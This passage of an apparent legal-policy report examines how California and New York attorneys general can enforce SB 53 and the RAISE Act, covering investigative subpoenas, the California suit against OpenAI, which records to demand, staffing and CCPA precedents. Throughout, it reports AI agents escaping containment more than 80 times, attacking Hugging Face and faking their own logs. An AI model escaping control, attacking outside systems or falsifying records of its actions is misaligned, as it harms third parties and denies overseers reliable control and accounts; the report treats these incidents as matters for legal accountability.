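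There is better evidence that the office was already inclined to use general law. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, published before SB 53 passed, lists the UCL among the laws that apply to AI companies. When Bonta discussed the investigation in September, he talked about monitoring the industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, according to Shopifreaks. The UCL also has decades of court decisions behind it, while a first case under SB 53 could produce a narrow ruling that weakens the act for later attorneys general.

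Bonta sued under general law, but he could still ask the court for permission to add claims under SB 53 if documents from OpenAI reveal a breach of its framework or a more serious incident among the 80. If the one-year limit on penalties applies, he would have until July 2027 to add claims about the attack itself, but only until late May or June for any violation connected with the first escapes.

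## Investigative subpoenas and their limits

An attorney general who suspects a violation needs the developer's internal records, most of which never become public. The office can demand them before suing by issuing an investigative subpoena, which orders a company to produce documents or a person to testify. It does not need a judge's permission, but only a judge can punish a company for ignoring the subpoena. Courts usually enforce these demands, so a company that resists is more likely to gain time and a narrower request than to keep everything secret.

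### Where the power comes from

Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act gives the attorney general a new power to inspect a developer or demand its test records. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to show the attorney general their safety protocols on request. The March 2026 amendments removed both duties. Attorneys general in both states therefore rely on older, general powers.

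California's investigative subpoena powers are in sections 11180 to 11191 of the Government Code's *Investigations And Hearings* (2007). The head of any state department may investigate "subjects under the jurisdiction of the department", and the attorney general heads the Department of Justice. The attorney general can copy records, send written questions, require testimony, and ask other state or federal agencies to assist.

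Bonta has a further power over OpenAI because California's attorney general supervises charities, including the OpenAI Foundation. Under Government Code section 12589, his office can order a person to attend and give information on 14 days' notice. The order has the same force as a subpoena, though a court can alter it.

The New York attorney general's main source of subpoena power is Executive Law section 63(12), which covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business. Violating the RAISE Act would be an illegal act, but a developer that missed one report could object that the violation was not repeated. The attorney general could answer that the investigation is meant to find out whether there were others. The state's consumer-protection law also allows subpoenas for suspected deception, and another part of section 63 allows inquiries into public safety if the governor approves.

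### From a demand to contempt

A dispute over a subpoena usually goes through these steps:

1. The office writes a demand that lists the documents, the period they cover and a deadline.
2. Someone delivers it to a company officer or another person authorized to accept legal papers.
3. The company's lawyers send written objections, for instance that a request is vague or covers legal advice.
4. The two sides negotiate. They often agree on search terms, on which employees' files to search, and on delivery in batches.
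5. If talks fail, the office asks a court to compel the company to comply. The company can also go to court first with a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel the subpoena. In New York, it must first ask the attorney general to withdraw or change the demand.
6. If a judge orders production and the company still refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines or jail.

The office cannot skip the fifth step because, as the article *Gone Fishing?* explains, a public body in California cannot enforce its own subpoena. New York's procedure is similar. In *City of New York v. HomeAway.com, Inc*, city lawyers had to ask the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to enforce a subpoena against a rental website.

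The California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) shows how quickly courts can act when a company does not respond to a subpoena. On 14 December 1960, a deputy attorney general investigating the concrete-block industry for anticompetitive conduct subpoenaed documents from a manufacturer called Rocklite. Six days later a judge ordered Rocklite to explain why it had not complied, and on 4 January ordered it to produce the documents. When Rocklite still did nothing, the judge fined it $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it obeyed.

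The justices annulled the contempt order only because the state had served its papers improperly, giving them to a sales manager and an office manager without the required notice that the managers were receiving them on the company's behalf. But the justices held that the attorney general can demand evidence without filing charges, and can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". The law must authorize the inquiry, the request must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The California Supreme Court later cited *Brovelli* when it wrote that courts construe these powers liberally.

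New York requires slightly more. Under *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), a decision of the state's highest court, the attorney general needs some factual basis for the inquiry, and the documents sought must be reasonably related to it.

An investigation under SB 53 or the RAISE Act should easily meet either standard. If a developer promises a biological-weapons test and then releases a model without publishing a result, the attorney general has a reason to ask for the test records. The developer cannot defeat the subpoena by insisting that it ran the test, because the attorney general is investigating whether it did.

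### Demands that cover too much

In *Airbnb, Inc. v Schneiderman* (2014), New York judge Gerald Connolly quashed an attorney general's subpoena for being too broad. State law restricted short-term rentals of whole apartments, and Attorney General Eric Schneiderman suspected that many Airbnb hosts were breaking it. His subpoena, quoted in the opinion, demanded a spreadsheet of "all Hosts" renting accommodation in New York State, with their names, contact details and rental dates. According to CBS News' *Judge Blocks State AG's Subpoena About Airbnb Sublets*, the subpoena covered nearly 16,000 hosts over three years.

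*Airbnb Subpoena Quashed as Overbroad* (Commercial Division Blog, 2014) reports that the judge rejected Airbnb's arguments that the subpoena was an unfounded fishing expedition, was burdensome, and improperly sought confidential information. He also saw evidence that a substantial number of hosts might be breaking the law. But the subpoena was overbroad because the spreadsheet it demanded would have included hosts outside New York City and hosts who were not renting out their entire home, and the housing law did not apply to either group. A spokesman for Schneiderman told Skift that the office would reissue the subpoena.

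The New York attorney general's office issued a new subpoena and settled with Airbnb over it eight days after the court ruled for the company, according to *New York Attorney General, Airbnb reach settlement over user records subpoena* (Huddleston, 2014). Airbnb agreed to hand over records without hosts' names, and the office could then ask for the identities of hosts it wanted to investigate. The ruling therefore delayed the state by about a week and gave thousands of hosts some privacy.

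An AI developer should expect a similar result. If an attorney general demanded every safety test the company had ever run, a judge might well refuse to enforce the demand, because many of those tests would involve models too small for either act or risks that neither act covers. The attorney general could then ask for only the catastrophic-risk tests of one named model, so an overbreadth objection gives the developer a good reason to negotiate but rarely ends an investigation.

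### Freedom of association and speech

A subpoena that exposes a group's members or donors faces a stricter test, because people may stop supporting an unpopular cause if the government can find out who they are. In *Evergreen Association v. Schneiderman* (2017), New York's attorney general was investigating whether crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion, were practicing medicine without a license. A state appeals court agreed that there were grounds to investigate but required a narrower subpoena to protect the centers' freedom of association.

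The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) settled where such a group can object. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded 28 categories of documents from another anti-abortion organization, including the names, addresses and employers of most of its donors. First Choice sued in federal court two days before its deadline. The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that the group had suffered no injury because no state court had yet ordered it to produce anything.

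All nine justices rejected that view on 29 April 2026. They reasoned that the demand could frighten donors away as soon as it arrived, whether or not a court enforced it, so the group could go straight to federal court. They did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

Lawyers for businesses hope to extend the ruling. Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AG’s Subpoena Power Over Donor Information* suggests that any organization might now claim an injury when an attorney general's request burdens a constitutional right. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* advises subpoena recipients to record their objections early, negotiate, and consider suing in federal court.

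The ruling in *First Choice* offers little help to a developer that wants to withhold test results. The justices distinguished *Reisman v. Caplin* (1964), in which the challengers objected only to what might happen if a court enforced the subpoena, and had to wait for an enforcement proceeding. A demand for hacking evaluations looks more like *Reisman*, since it reveals nobody's political associations. A demand for a developer's correspondence with political groups that oppose AI regulation, or for the donors of a nonprofit that tests models, would be much closer to *First Choice*, although an attorney general could still ask that nonprofit for its test data.

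An attorney general's motive can also make a subpoena unlawful. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's platform X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation and demanded the group's funding sources, internal records and communications about X. A press release from his office called the group "a radical anti-free speech organization". In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order barring Paxton from enforcing the demand because it was probably retaliation for protected speech.

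The case is a weaker precedent than that outcome suggests, because Paxton did not dispute in the trial court that the demand was retaliatory. Most attorneys general would contest the motive, and a developer would need evidence to prove it. One of the three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, also agreed only with the result. According to Courthouse News, she did not think the chilling effect on speech was enough by itself to show harm.

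A developer could find evidence of retaliation if an attorney general opened an investigation just after the company campaigned against a bill, and criticized the company's politics when announcing it. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI, by contrast, followed a cyberattack. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, when Bonta announced the subpoena he talked about developers' duty to ensure that their models do not carry out such attacks. OpenAI therefore has almost no basis for a retaliation claim.

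### Trade secrets, legal advice and out-of-state companies

Developers' right to redact trade secrets from published documents does not extend to subpoenas. California recognizes a trade-secret privilege, but a company cannot use it to conceal fraud or cause injustice, and courts usually protect secrets by restricting who may see them. California's investigation statute makes it a misdemeanor for officials to divulge confidential business information from subpoenaed records, with exceptions such as court testimony. A developer could still reasonably ask for more protection for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, such as letting investigators read them only on a computer at the developer's offices.

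Legal privilege is a stronger barrier. A company may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and often documents that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails a lawyer to ask whether an escaped agent triggers SB 53, the email is probably privileged, but the server log of the escape is not.

Companies sometimes have lawyers commission an incident investigation, hoping to make the whole report privileged. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers a forensic firm's report on the bank's data breach, because it would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. California courts do not have to follow that ruling, but Bonta could make the same argument about any internal review that OpenAI needed to repair its systems.

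Enforcing subpoenas against out-of-state developers is a bigger problem for New York than for California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters. New York's attorney general would have to show that a developer has enough connection with the state for its courts to enforce a subpoena. Doing business there and registering with the DFS office should normally be enough, and the company must then produce any records it controls, wherever it stores them. Former employees and outside contractors in other states are harder to reach, since the attorney general may need help from a court where they live. A foreign developer with no American staff or assets could probably ignore a subpoena.

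An attorney general who pursues an organization in another jurisdiction risks being sued there, as Paxton was. Media Matters had no significant ties to Texas, and Paxton sent someone to deliver the demand in Washington, D.C. The D.C. Circuit held that he could therefore be sued there. Regulatory Oversight, a law-firm publication, describes the decision as part of a growing willingness among federal courts to take such cases. If New York's attorney general sent someone to San Francisco with a subpoena, a developer with a constitutional objection might try to sue in California instead of New York.

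### The dispute over OpenAI's answers

*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena for more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. On the day Bonta's office served it, OpenAI disclosed that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations because of "misaligned activity" by its models, Duball reports.

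The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI then "thwarted" the investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No judge has ruled on the allegations.

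The two accounts may overlap. OpenAI told the office about the more than 80 losses of control, so its answers included at least one important new fact. It also had less than seven weeks between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, a short time for a large company to search and review its records. Bonta's previous investigation of OpenAI, into its restructuring, lasted about a year and a half and ended in negotiated concessions, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

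The redactions are harder for OpenAI to defend. It had already sent the messages to outsiders, which usually defeats a claim of legal privilege and weakens a claim of trade secrecy. It might have removed names to protect the recipients, but it could have given those names to the office in confidence.

As far as is publicly known, Bonta sued without first asking a court to enforce the subpoenas. He would probably have won at least part of such a motion under *Brovelli*, because the attack gave him an obvious reason to investigate and records of similar incidents are relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. But OpenAI could have appealed an enforcement order, and even if Bonta had finally won, he would have gotten only documents. Meanwhile, OpenAI would have kept testing new models, and the probable one-year limit on SB 53 penalties would have kept running. By suing, he can ask for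 an order changing how OpenAI runs its tests while he continues to collect evidence.

Filing a lawsuit gives the Attorney General better tools for collecting evidence. In a California lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand documents ten days after serving the complaint, and the defendant ordinarily has 30 days to respond. The state can question OpenAI's engineers under oath, ask the company to admit specific facts, and subpoena other organizations. Some of this was possible before the lawsuit, but the judge in a lawsuit has stronger remedies for evasion. For example, if OpenAI disobeyed an order to produce its monitoring records, the judge could treat it as proven that the company's staff had seen the earlier escapes.

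A lawsuit also has drawbacks for the state. Discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides, must relate to the dispute described in the complaint, while an investigation can range more widely. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case or restrict discovery, and it can demand evidence itself. For instance, it could subpoena Cal OES for the reasoning behind the agency's view that the July attack did not have to be reported.

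### Asking for the right AI records

In an ordinary false-advertising case, an investigator can ask for the advertisement and the emails about it, but a request for a frontier model's "safety tests" is ambiguous. During training, a developer saves many versions of the model, called checkpoints, and may test one and release another. The same checkpoint can also behave differently depending on its instructions, the tools it can use and whether its safety filters are on. A company could truthfully answer a request for tests of "GPT-5.3-Codex" and leave out a worse result from a checkpoint that its staff knew by another name.

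Subpoenas therefore have to identify records precisely:

| What to request | What it could prove |
|---|---|
| A list of checkpoints, with internal names, dates and uses | Whether the company tested the version it released |
| Complete evaluation logs, including failed and abandoned runs | Whether the published results were selective |
| The settings, tools and scoring software for each run | Whether two results are comparable |
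| Network logs and security alerts | When agents escaped, and when staff could have known |
| Drafts of the system card and release approvals | What decision-makers knew when they made a public claim |
| Records of training compute | Whether the model passes the 10^26 threshold |

The office would do best to ask in two stages. It could first send written questions about which checkpoints and tests exist, what the company calls them and where it stores the logs, and then demand the relevant logs. This avoids Airbnb's objection and spares investigators millions of pages they cannot search. Bonta needs records from at least late May, when an agent first reached the internet, to late July, a much longer period than OpenAI let outside researchers study.

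Some evidence may already be gone. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state AI laws require incident reports without specifying what evidence developers must keep. The five-year retention rule in SB 53 and the RAISE Act applies to the unredacted information behind published documents, which need not include every raw log. A developer that routinely deletes logs after 90 days may be breaking neither law. An attorney general should therefore begin by writing to the company to demand that it preserve logs and checkpoints. Under California law, anyone who knowingly destroys evidence that is about to be produced in an investigation commits a crime. (Illinois's newer AI law requires annual independent audits, so auditors there may hold another copy of some records.)

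Saved checkpoints are valuable because a subpoena can obtain only what already exists and cannot make a developer run a test it skipped. With access to the checkpoint, the state's own expert could run that test, ideally on the developer's computers so that the model's weights stay there. The result would show what the model can do, but not what the company knew when it released the model. Models also respond differently from one run to the next, so an expert might fail to reproduce an escape that really happened.

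Even complete logs can be inaccurate. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some of their own logs, so investigators cannot rely on an agent's account of its actions. They need records that the agents could not alter, and some of the best may be on the servers of Hugging Face and the 100 organizations that OpenAI notified.

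## Technical staff and expertise

Enforcing either law requires people who can understand the test records a developer hands over to the state. California's governor proposed eight posts for the attorney general's work on SB 53, and New York's attorney general announced an AI unit about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. Both offices will probably need outside experts for much of the technical work, at least at first. How much that weakens them depends on the violation, since some cases require knowledge of machine learning and others only require comparing two dates.

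### What the work requires

Lawyers decide which violation to allege and how to prove it in court. Investigators find and preserve records, interview employees and reconstruct who knew what and when. In an AI case, some investigators also need digital forensics skills to tell whether a person or an AI agent has altered a server log. Attorneys general already use both lawyers and investigators in data-breach and fraud cases.

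The attorneys general have had less need for machine-learning specialists, who can judge whether a test could have detected the danger it was designed to detect. Suppose a developer gives a model two attempts at a hacking task, sees both fail, and reports that the model can't do it. If the model succeeds on average once in 20 independent attempts, there is a less than 10% chance that either of the two would succeed. An attacker who tried 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A specialist would ask how many attempts the model had, what tools it had, and whether its safety filters had made it refuse, while a lawyer might not think to ask.

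A framework is easier to check than a test report because any careful lawyer can see whether it covers the ten required topics. Judging whether its danger thresholds are sensible requires scientific knowledge, but neither act sets a standard for them, so an attorney general may never have to make that judgment.

### California's eight posts

The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's 2026–27 budget requests, under which the attorney general's department would have 6,093 positions in total.

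| Office and law | Posts | Money in 2026–27 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million | General Fund |
| Attorney general, AI Transparency Act | 4 | $1.2 million | UCL Fund |
| Attorney general, social media warning labels | 2 | $595,000 | UCL Fund |
| Cal OES, SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 | General Fund |

The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* backed all four requests as proposed.

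The figure of eight positions comes from an earlier version of the bill. In August 2025, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the department wanted eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in its Consumer Protection Section, plus outside consultants, and could not absorb the cost. Under that version, the attorney general would also have received incident reports, published annual summaries of them and updated the definition of a large developer. Legislators then gave most of that work to other agencies, but the request stayed at eight. The staff should therefore have more time for investigations than the department first assumed. None of the listed jobs is for a machine-learning researcher, though an "IT specialist" could be one.

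The funding averages $275,000 per position, which must cover salary, benefits and overheads. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. The budget year began on 1 July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, so the office probably had few people dedicated to the law when the Midas Project made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

If four of the eight SB 53 staff are attorneys, they could probably litigate about two cases at a time. This estimate is based on the department's request for staff to pursue illegal online gambling. The department expected two deputy attorneys general and a legal secretary, helped by software and financial consultants, to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. The same ratio gives two to four cases for four attorneys, but a suit against a leading AI developer would be harder than most gambling cases, so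 two is more realistic. The complaint against OpenAI alone names eight lawyers, but it is a weaker guide because such lists usually include supervisors who spend only part of their time on a case. Two cases at a time is still a fair number when the law covers only a few companies.

The attorney general can also pay for consumer-protection cases from the UCL Fund, which holds penalties from earlier cases. But the state borrowed $280 million from the fund over two years, and the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee expected its balance to fall from $216 million in 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28, but that date isn't binding. Until then, the fund has little money for unexpected expenses, such as extra expert witnesses in the OpenAI case.

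Bonta has been trying to build wider expertise. In February he said his office was "beefing up" its knowledge through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He did not say how many people it would employ. A bill then before the legislature, SB 69, would have required such a programme, with specialist legal and technical staff. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that applying existing law to AI "may demand significant subject matter expertise". The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) reports the department's cost estimate of $7 million a year for 28 posts. This suggests that the department considered eight posts well short of a full AI programme, though the estimate included criminal lawyers and administrators, so it doesn't mean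 that SB 53 needs 28 people.

Cal OES asked for two people to set up its reporting channels. It also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose analysts could help interpret an attack like the one on Hugging Face. According to the author notes by Singer and colleagues, Cal OES has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who moved there from Oxford after working on the *Trust but Verify* report on carrying out SB 53. The state is competing with AI companies for such people. The same notes record that Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic and that Dean Ball, who advised the group, has gone to OpenAI.

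### New York's new unit

Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, draft policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, so the unit's leadership is legal rather than technical.

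ASSET sits in that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, as Fingerlakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports. The bureau's staff already know how to investigate technology companies. The office was still hiring, and news coverage of the announcement did not give a headcount or budget.

The unit's remit is much wider than frontier AI. It includes digital scams, data security, AI-generated intimate images, chatbots that fail to respond to suicidal users, and a law on children's chatbots that takes effect in June 2027. Unlike a missing summary of internal-use risks, frauds and harm to children produce identifiable victims who complain. If ASSET turns out to have only a handful of specialists, the RAISE Act could easily get a small share of their time, particularly if investigators in other bureaus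 keep asking for help.

New York, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to pay assessments that support state oversight, according to EconoTimes, and these cover the DFS office's costs. The office therefore depends less on each year's general budget than California's eight posts do. The weakness is that few companies pay. If five companies split the cost of a hypothetical $5 million office equally, each would owe $1 million and have a reason to argue that the office was too big. A charge spread over thousands of banks would meet less resistance from any one of them. The assessments also don't fund ASSET, which relies on other money in the attorney general's budget.

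The DFS office could still save ASSET a good deal of work. If its staff learn to read internal-use summaries well, they can identify a suspicious one and explain what makes it suspicious before the attorney general opens a case. But the office made its first full-time hire only in September, so it may not be able to help when the first summaries arrive in 2027.

### Borrowing expertise

An attorney general can hire a consultant to read test logs and a witness to explain them in court. This suits a small office, which needs deep knowledge of biological-weapons tests for one case and of network security for another. But many people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on developers for access, and the defence will ask about those ties in court. An office also hires consultants after deciding there is a case, so they don't help it notice one.

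Reports by outside evaluators cost the state nothing, but developers can shape them, as OpenAI did when it limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine. An attorney general can subpoena an evaluator for unpublished results. The office would usually also need an evaluator to testify, because a court may treat the report alone as hearsay, an out-of-court statement that the other side cannot question.

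A whistleblower can tell investigators what to ask for, such as a checkpoint's internal name. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety employees report concerns anonymously within the company and to update them monthly on any investigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those updates create dated records of what managers knew. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized annual figures on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, which will give the public some idea of how often employees come forward.

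Late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. This leaves a serious gap in technical evidence, because developers often hire outsiders to try to break a model's safeguards. James's office has also encouraged AI workers to report unsafe practices, although the RAISE Act itself doesn't protect them.

Agencies can also share what they know. A Cal OES analyst could help the attorney general understand an incident report, though this would be awkward in the OpenAI case because the agency considers the attack not reportable.

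### California's auditor laws

California may eventually have a better source of outside expertise. In 2026 it enacted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognized system of AI auditing, including independent verification organizations. Connecticut and Virginia have also done this, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In an August 2025 summary, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations said AB 1405 would let qualified auditors enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for them.

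The legislature passed the bills by the end of August, and Newsom had until 30 September to act on them. California statutes usually take effect on the following 1 January, so the system is unlikely to produce audits before 2027. StateScoop reports that Newsom ordered officials in September to speed up the system's rollout.

Neither the register of auditors nor SB 53 requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The recommendations Newsom received in November proposed making independent testing mandatory, which suggests that frontier developers can still refuse it. Another 2026 California law, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to commission independent child-safety audits.

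The draft of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Appropriations analysed would have helped the attorney general much more. From 2030 each large developer would have had to hire an auditor every year to assess whether it had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days of finishing. That would have given a small office an expert opinion, at the developer's expense, on the point it has to prove. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and the draft's only safeguard against this was a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation by an auditor.

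### How much a small staff matters

Eight positions seem very few for an office facing companies that can hire any law firm and understand their models better than anyone else. If the office can't challenge a developer's account of its own tests, enforcement might have no practical effect.

Many violations require no such challenge. An attorney general may be able to show that a transparency report is missing or an incident report is late by checking dates, and that a statement is false by comparing two of the company's own documents.

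This reply is stronger than it first appears because the acts require so little of the tests themselves. The developer that gave its model two attempts at a hacking task tested it poorly, but probably broke neither law unless its framework promised more or it described the result misleadingly. If a weak test is not itself a violation, an attorney general doesn't need a specialist to prove that the test was weak.

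But the easy cases will often be the least valuable. A company can publish a missing page in an afternoon, and a court that bases the penalty on severity may impose a very small one. In cases about whether a model had long-range autonomy, or whether an escape "materially increased" catastrophic risk, both sides would call expert witnesses. California can probably afford experts for one or two of these cases at a time.

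The shortage may do most harm before any case begins, because someone has to read each system card, compare it with the framework and notice any missing safeguard. A watchdog group did this publicly for GPT-5.3-Codex within days. So few companies are covered that one or two specialists could probably read every framework and system card they publish. Hiring those specialists would do more for SB 53 than hiring the same number of lawyers.

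Bonta's choice of general law increases the need for expertise. To show that OpenAI's testing was unfair or a public nuisance, the state has to persuade a court that the company's containment was inadequate, which will require experts on sandboxes and agent behavior. Proving that a developer skipped a safeguard it had promised in its framework would require much less expertise. An office with few specialists has good reason to look for that kind of case, provided the developer's promise was specific enough for the office to prove a breach.

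## California's privacy enforcement record

California's attorney general has enforced a new disclosure law against technology companies before. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) took effect on 1 January 2020, six years before SB 53. The office's CCPA cases give some idea of when the first SB 53 case might come, what it might concern and how much a developer might pay.

The CCPA requires a business to tell consumers what personal information it collects and whether it sells that information. Consumers can opt out of the sale of their data through a link on the company's website or by switching on the Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser setting that sends the request to every site they visit. A business needs permission before it sells data about anyone under 16. The original penalties were up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one.

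The attorney general began enforcing the act on 1 July 2020 and was at first the only public official who could. The California Privacy Protection Agency, or CalPrivacy, now shares the work and announced its first enforcement actions in 2025, according to Cooley (2026). Until the end of 2022, the attorney general had to notify a business of an alleged violation and give it 30 days to fix ("cure") the problem, a right that SB 53 does not give developers.

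### The settlements so far

The office finds some of its targets through investigative sweeps, in which it writes to many businesses in one industry about a possible violation. The table draws on the announcements collected with *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing*, and on *When It Comes to Data Privacy* and *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview*, all published by the California Attorney General's Office in 2026. National Law Review gives the date of Sephora's notice, Nixon Peabody (2024) gives the date of DoorDash's, and Data Protection Report (2026) traces the Disney case to the 2024 streaming sweep.

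| Company | Announced | Penalty | Alleged violation | What started the inquiry | Time to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | 24 August 2022 | $1.2 million | Hid its sale of data; ignored GPC requests | Sweep of online retailers | 14 months from notice |
| DoorDash | February 2024 | $375,000 | Sold customers' data without notice or an opt-out | Unclear | About 41 months from notice |
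| Tilting Point | June 2024 | $500,000 | Collected and shared children's data without parents' consent | Unclear | Unclear |
| Healthline | 1 July 2025 | $1.55 million | Ignored opt-outs; shared article titles that hinted at readers' illnesses | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sling TV | 30 October 2025 | $530,000 | Made opting out confusing; gave children too little protection | Sweep of streaming services, January 2024 | 21 months from sweep |
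| Jam City | 21 November 2025 | $1.4 million | Offered no proper opt-out in any of 21 apps; sold or shared some teenagers' data without consent | Unclear | Unclear |
| Disney | 11 February 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied opt-outs to only one service or device | Same streaming sweep | 25 months from sweep |
| General Motors | 8 May 2026 | $12.75 million | Secretly sold drivers' locations and driving data | Press report in 2024 | About two years from report |
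| Lyft | 29 October 2026 | $1.8 million | Offered no opt-out in its app | Unclear | Unclear |

The office described the General Motors settlement as its eighth enforcement action under the CCPA, so Lyft's is at least the ninth. The Jam City case might have come from a sweep of mobile apps, though the office did not say so when it announced the settlement.

### How long enforcement took

The first public case came almost 32 months after the CCPA took effect. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, but two restrictions added to the act from 1 January 2023 had similar delays. The first settlement over the alleged use of data for an improper new purpose, with Healthline, came 30 months later. The first over allegedly keeping data longer than needed, with General Motors, came after 40 months. If SB 53 follows the same pattern, its first public case will come between July 2028 and May 2029.

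The lack of an SB 53 case so far is weak evidence that the office is ignoring the law. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months. Eleven months after the CCPA took effect, the office had announced no CCPA settlements and was still more than six months from sending Sephora its notice.

A public settlement also comes late in the enforcement process. When the California Attorney General's Office announced the Sephora case, it disclosed that it had been sending notices to businesses for two years, since 1 July 2020. Bonta said that more than 100 other businesses had received them, according to Courthouse News. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Signals CCPA Enforcement Priorities in $1.2 Million Sephora Settlement* (2022) points out that before the announcement, the office had published only general summaries that did not name the companies.

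The office could be doing something similar under SB 53. In February it refused to confirm or deny an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it could privately press a developer to correct a framework even though the law does not require a warning. It may also publish less than it did about privacy, because SB 53 covers so few companies that readers could probably guess the developer's name from an anonymous summary.

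The right to cure explains little of the delay in the cases that became public. Sephora had 30 days to fix its website but settled 14 months after receiving its notice. The two streaming cases, which the office opened after the right had expired, took even longer. The right probably reduced the number of public cases, because a company that fixed its website in time faced no penalty. Without it, the office can seek a penalty from a developer even if the developer publishes a missing report the day after an investigator calls.

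All five inquiries with known durations took longer than a year, which would be a problem under SB 53 if the one-year limit on penalties applies. The office could file its complaint against General Motors on the day it announced the settlement only because it still had time to sue. In an SB 53 case, it might have to file before negotiating. A developer that expects the office to take two years has little reason to agree to suspend the limit, unless it wants to avoid an immediate and public lawsuit.

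The office has announced more settlements over time, from one in 2022 and none in 2023 to two in 2024, three in 2025 and at least three in 2026. Part of the increase comes from the January 2024 sweep of streaming services, which led to both the Sling TV and Disney settlements. In January 2026 the office began another sweep, asking retailers, grocers and hotels whether they use personal data to set individual prices. Judging by past sweeps, any settlements would come in late 2027 or 2028, and the lawyers working on them may also be needed to enforce SB 53.

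### How much companies paid

The median settlement is $1.4 million. The nine settlements total about $22.9 million, and General Motors accounts for more than half of that. The record penalty rose from $1.2 million in 2022 to $1.55 million in July 2025, then to $2.75 million and $12.75 million in the first half of 2026, so the median may understate what a serious violation would cost now.

Penalties did not closely follow company size. Jam City, a mobile game maker, paid nearly four times as much as DoorDash and about half as much as Disney. For a company as large as Disney or General Motors, the money matters much less than the publicity and the required changes to its business.

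The legal maximum seems to have had little influence on the amounts. General Motors sold data about "hundreds of thousands" of Californians. If there were only 200,000 and a court counted one unintentional violation for each, the maximum would have been $500 million, about 39 times what the company agreed to pay. The office had reasons to accept less. It found that the sales had not raised California drivers' insurance premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. General Motors had also earned only about $20 million from the sales nationwide, so the penalty equaled nearly two-thirds of that revenue.

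SB 53's higher cap per violation does not guarantee larger settlements. The median privacy settlement, $1.4 million, equals the maximum penalty for 560 unintentional CCPA violations, which a busy website could commit in minutes. Reaching $1.4 million under SB 53 would require at least two violations, so a developer that failed to file one report could not owe that much under SB 53 alone.

California has obtained much larger sums under other laws. In October 2026, Lyft reached two settlements with the state, agreeing to pay $1.8 million over its missing opt-out and $272.5 million over claims that it had misclassified drivers as independent contractors. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Lyft Agrees to $272.5 Million Settlement In California Driver Misclassification Lawsuit* that the driver case took six years of litigation and that its proceeds compensate people who drove for Lyft from 2016 through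 2020. Those drivers had allegedly lost pay and benefits, whereas a missing opt-out button usually causes people no financial loss.

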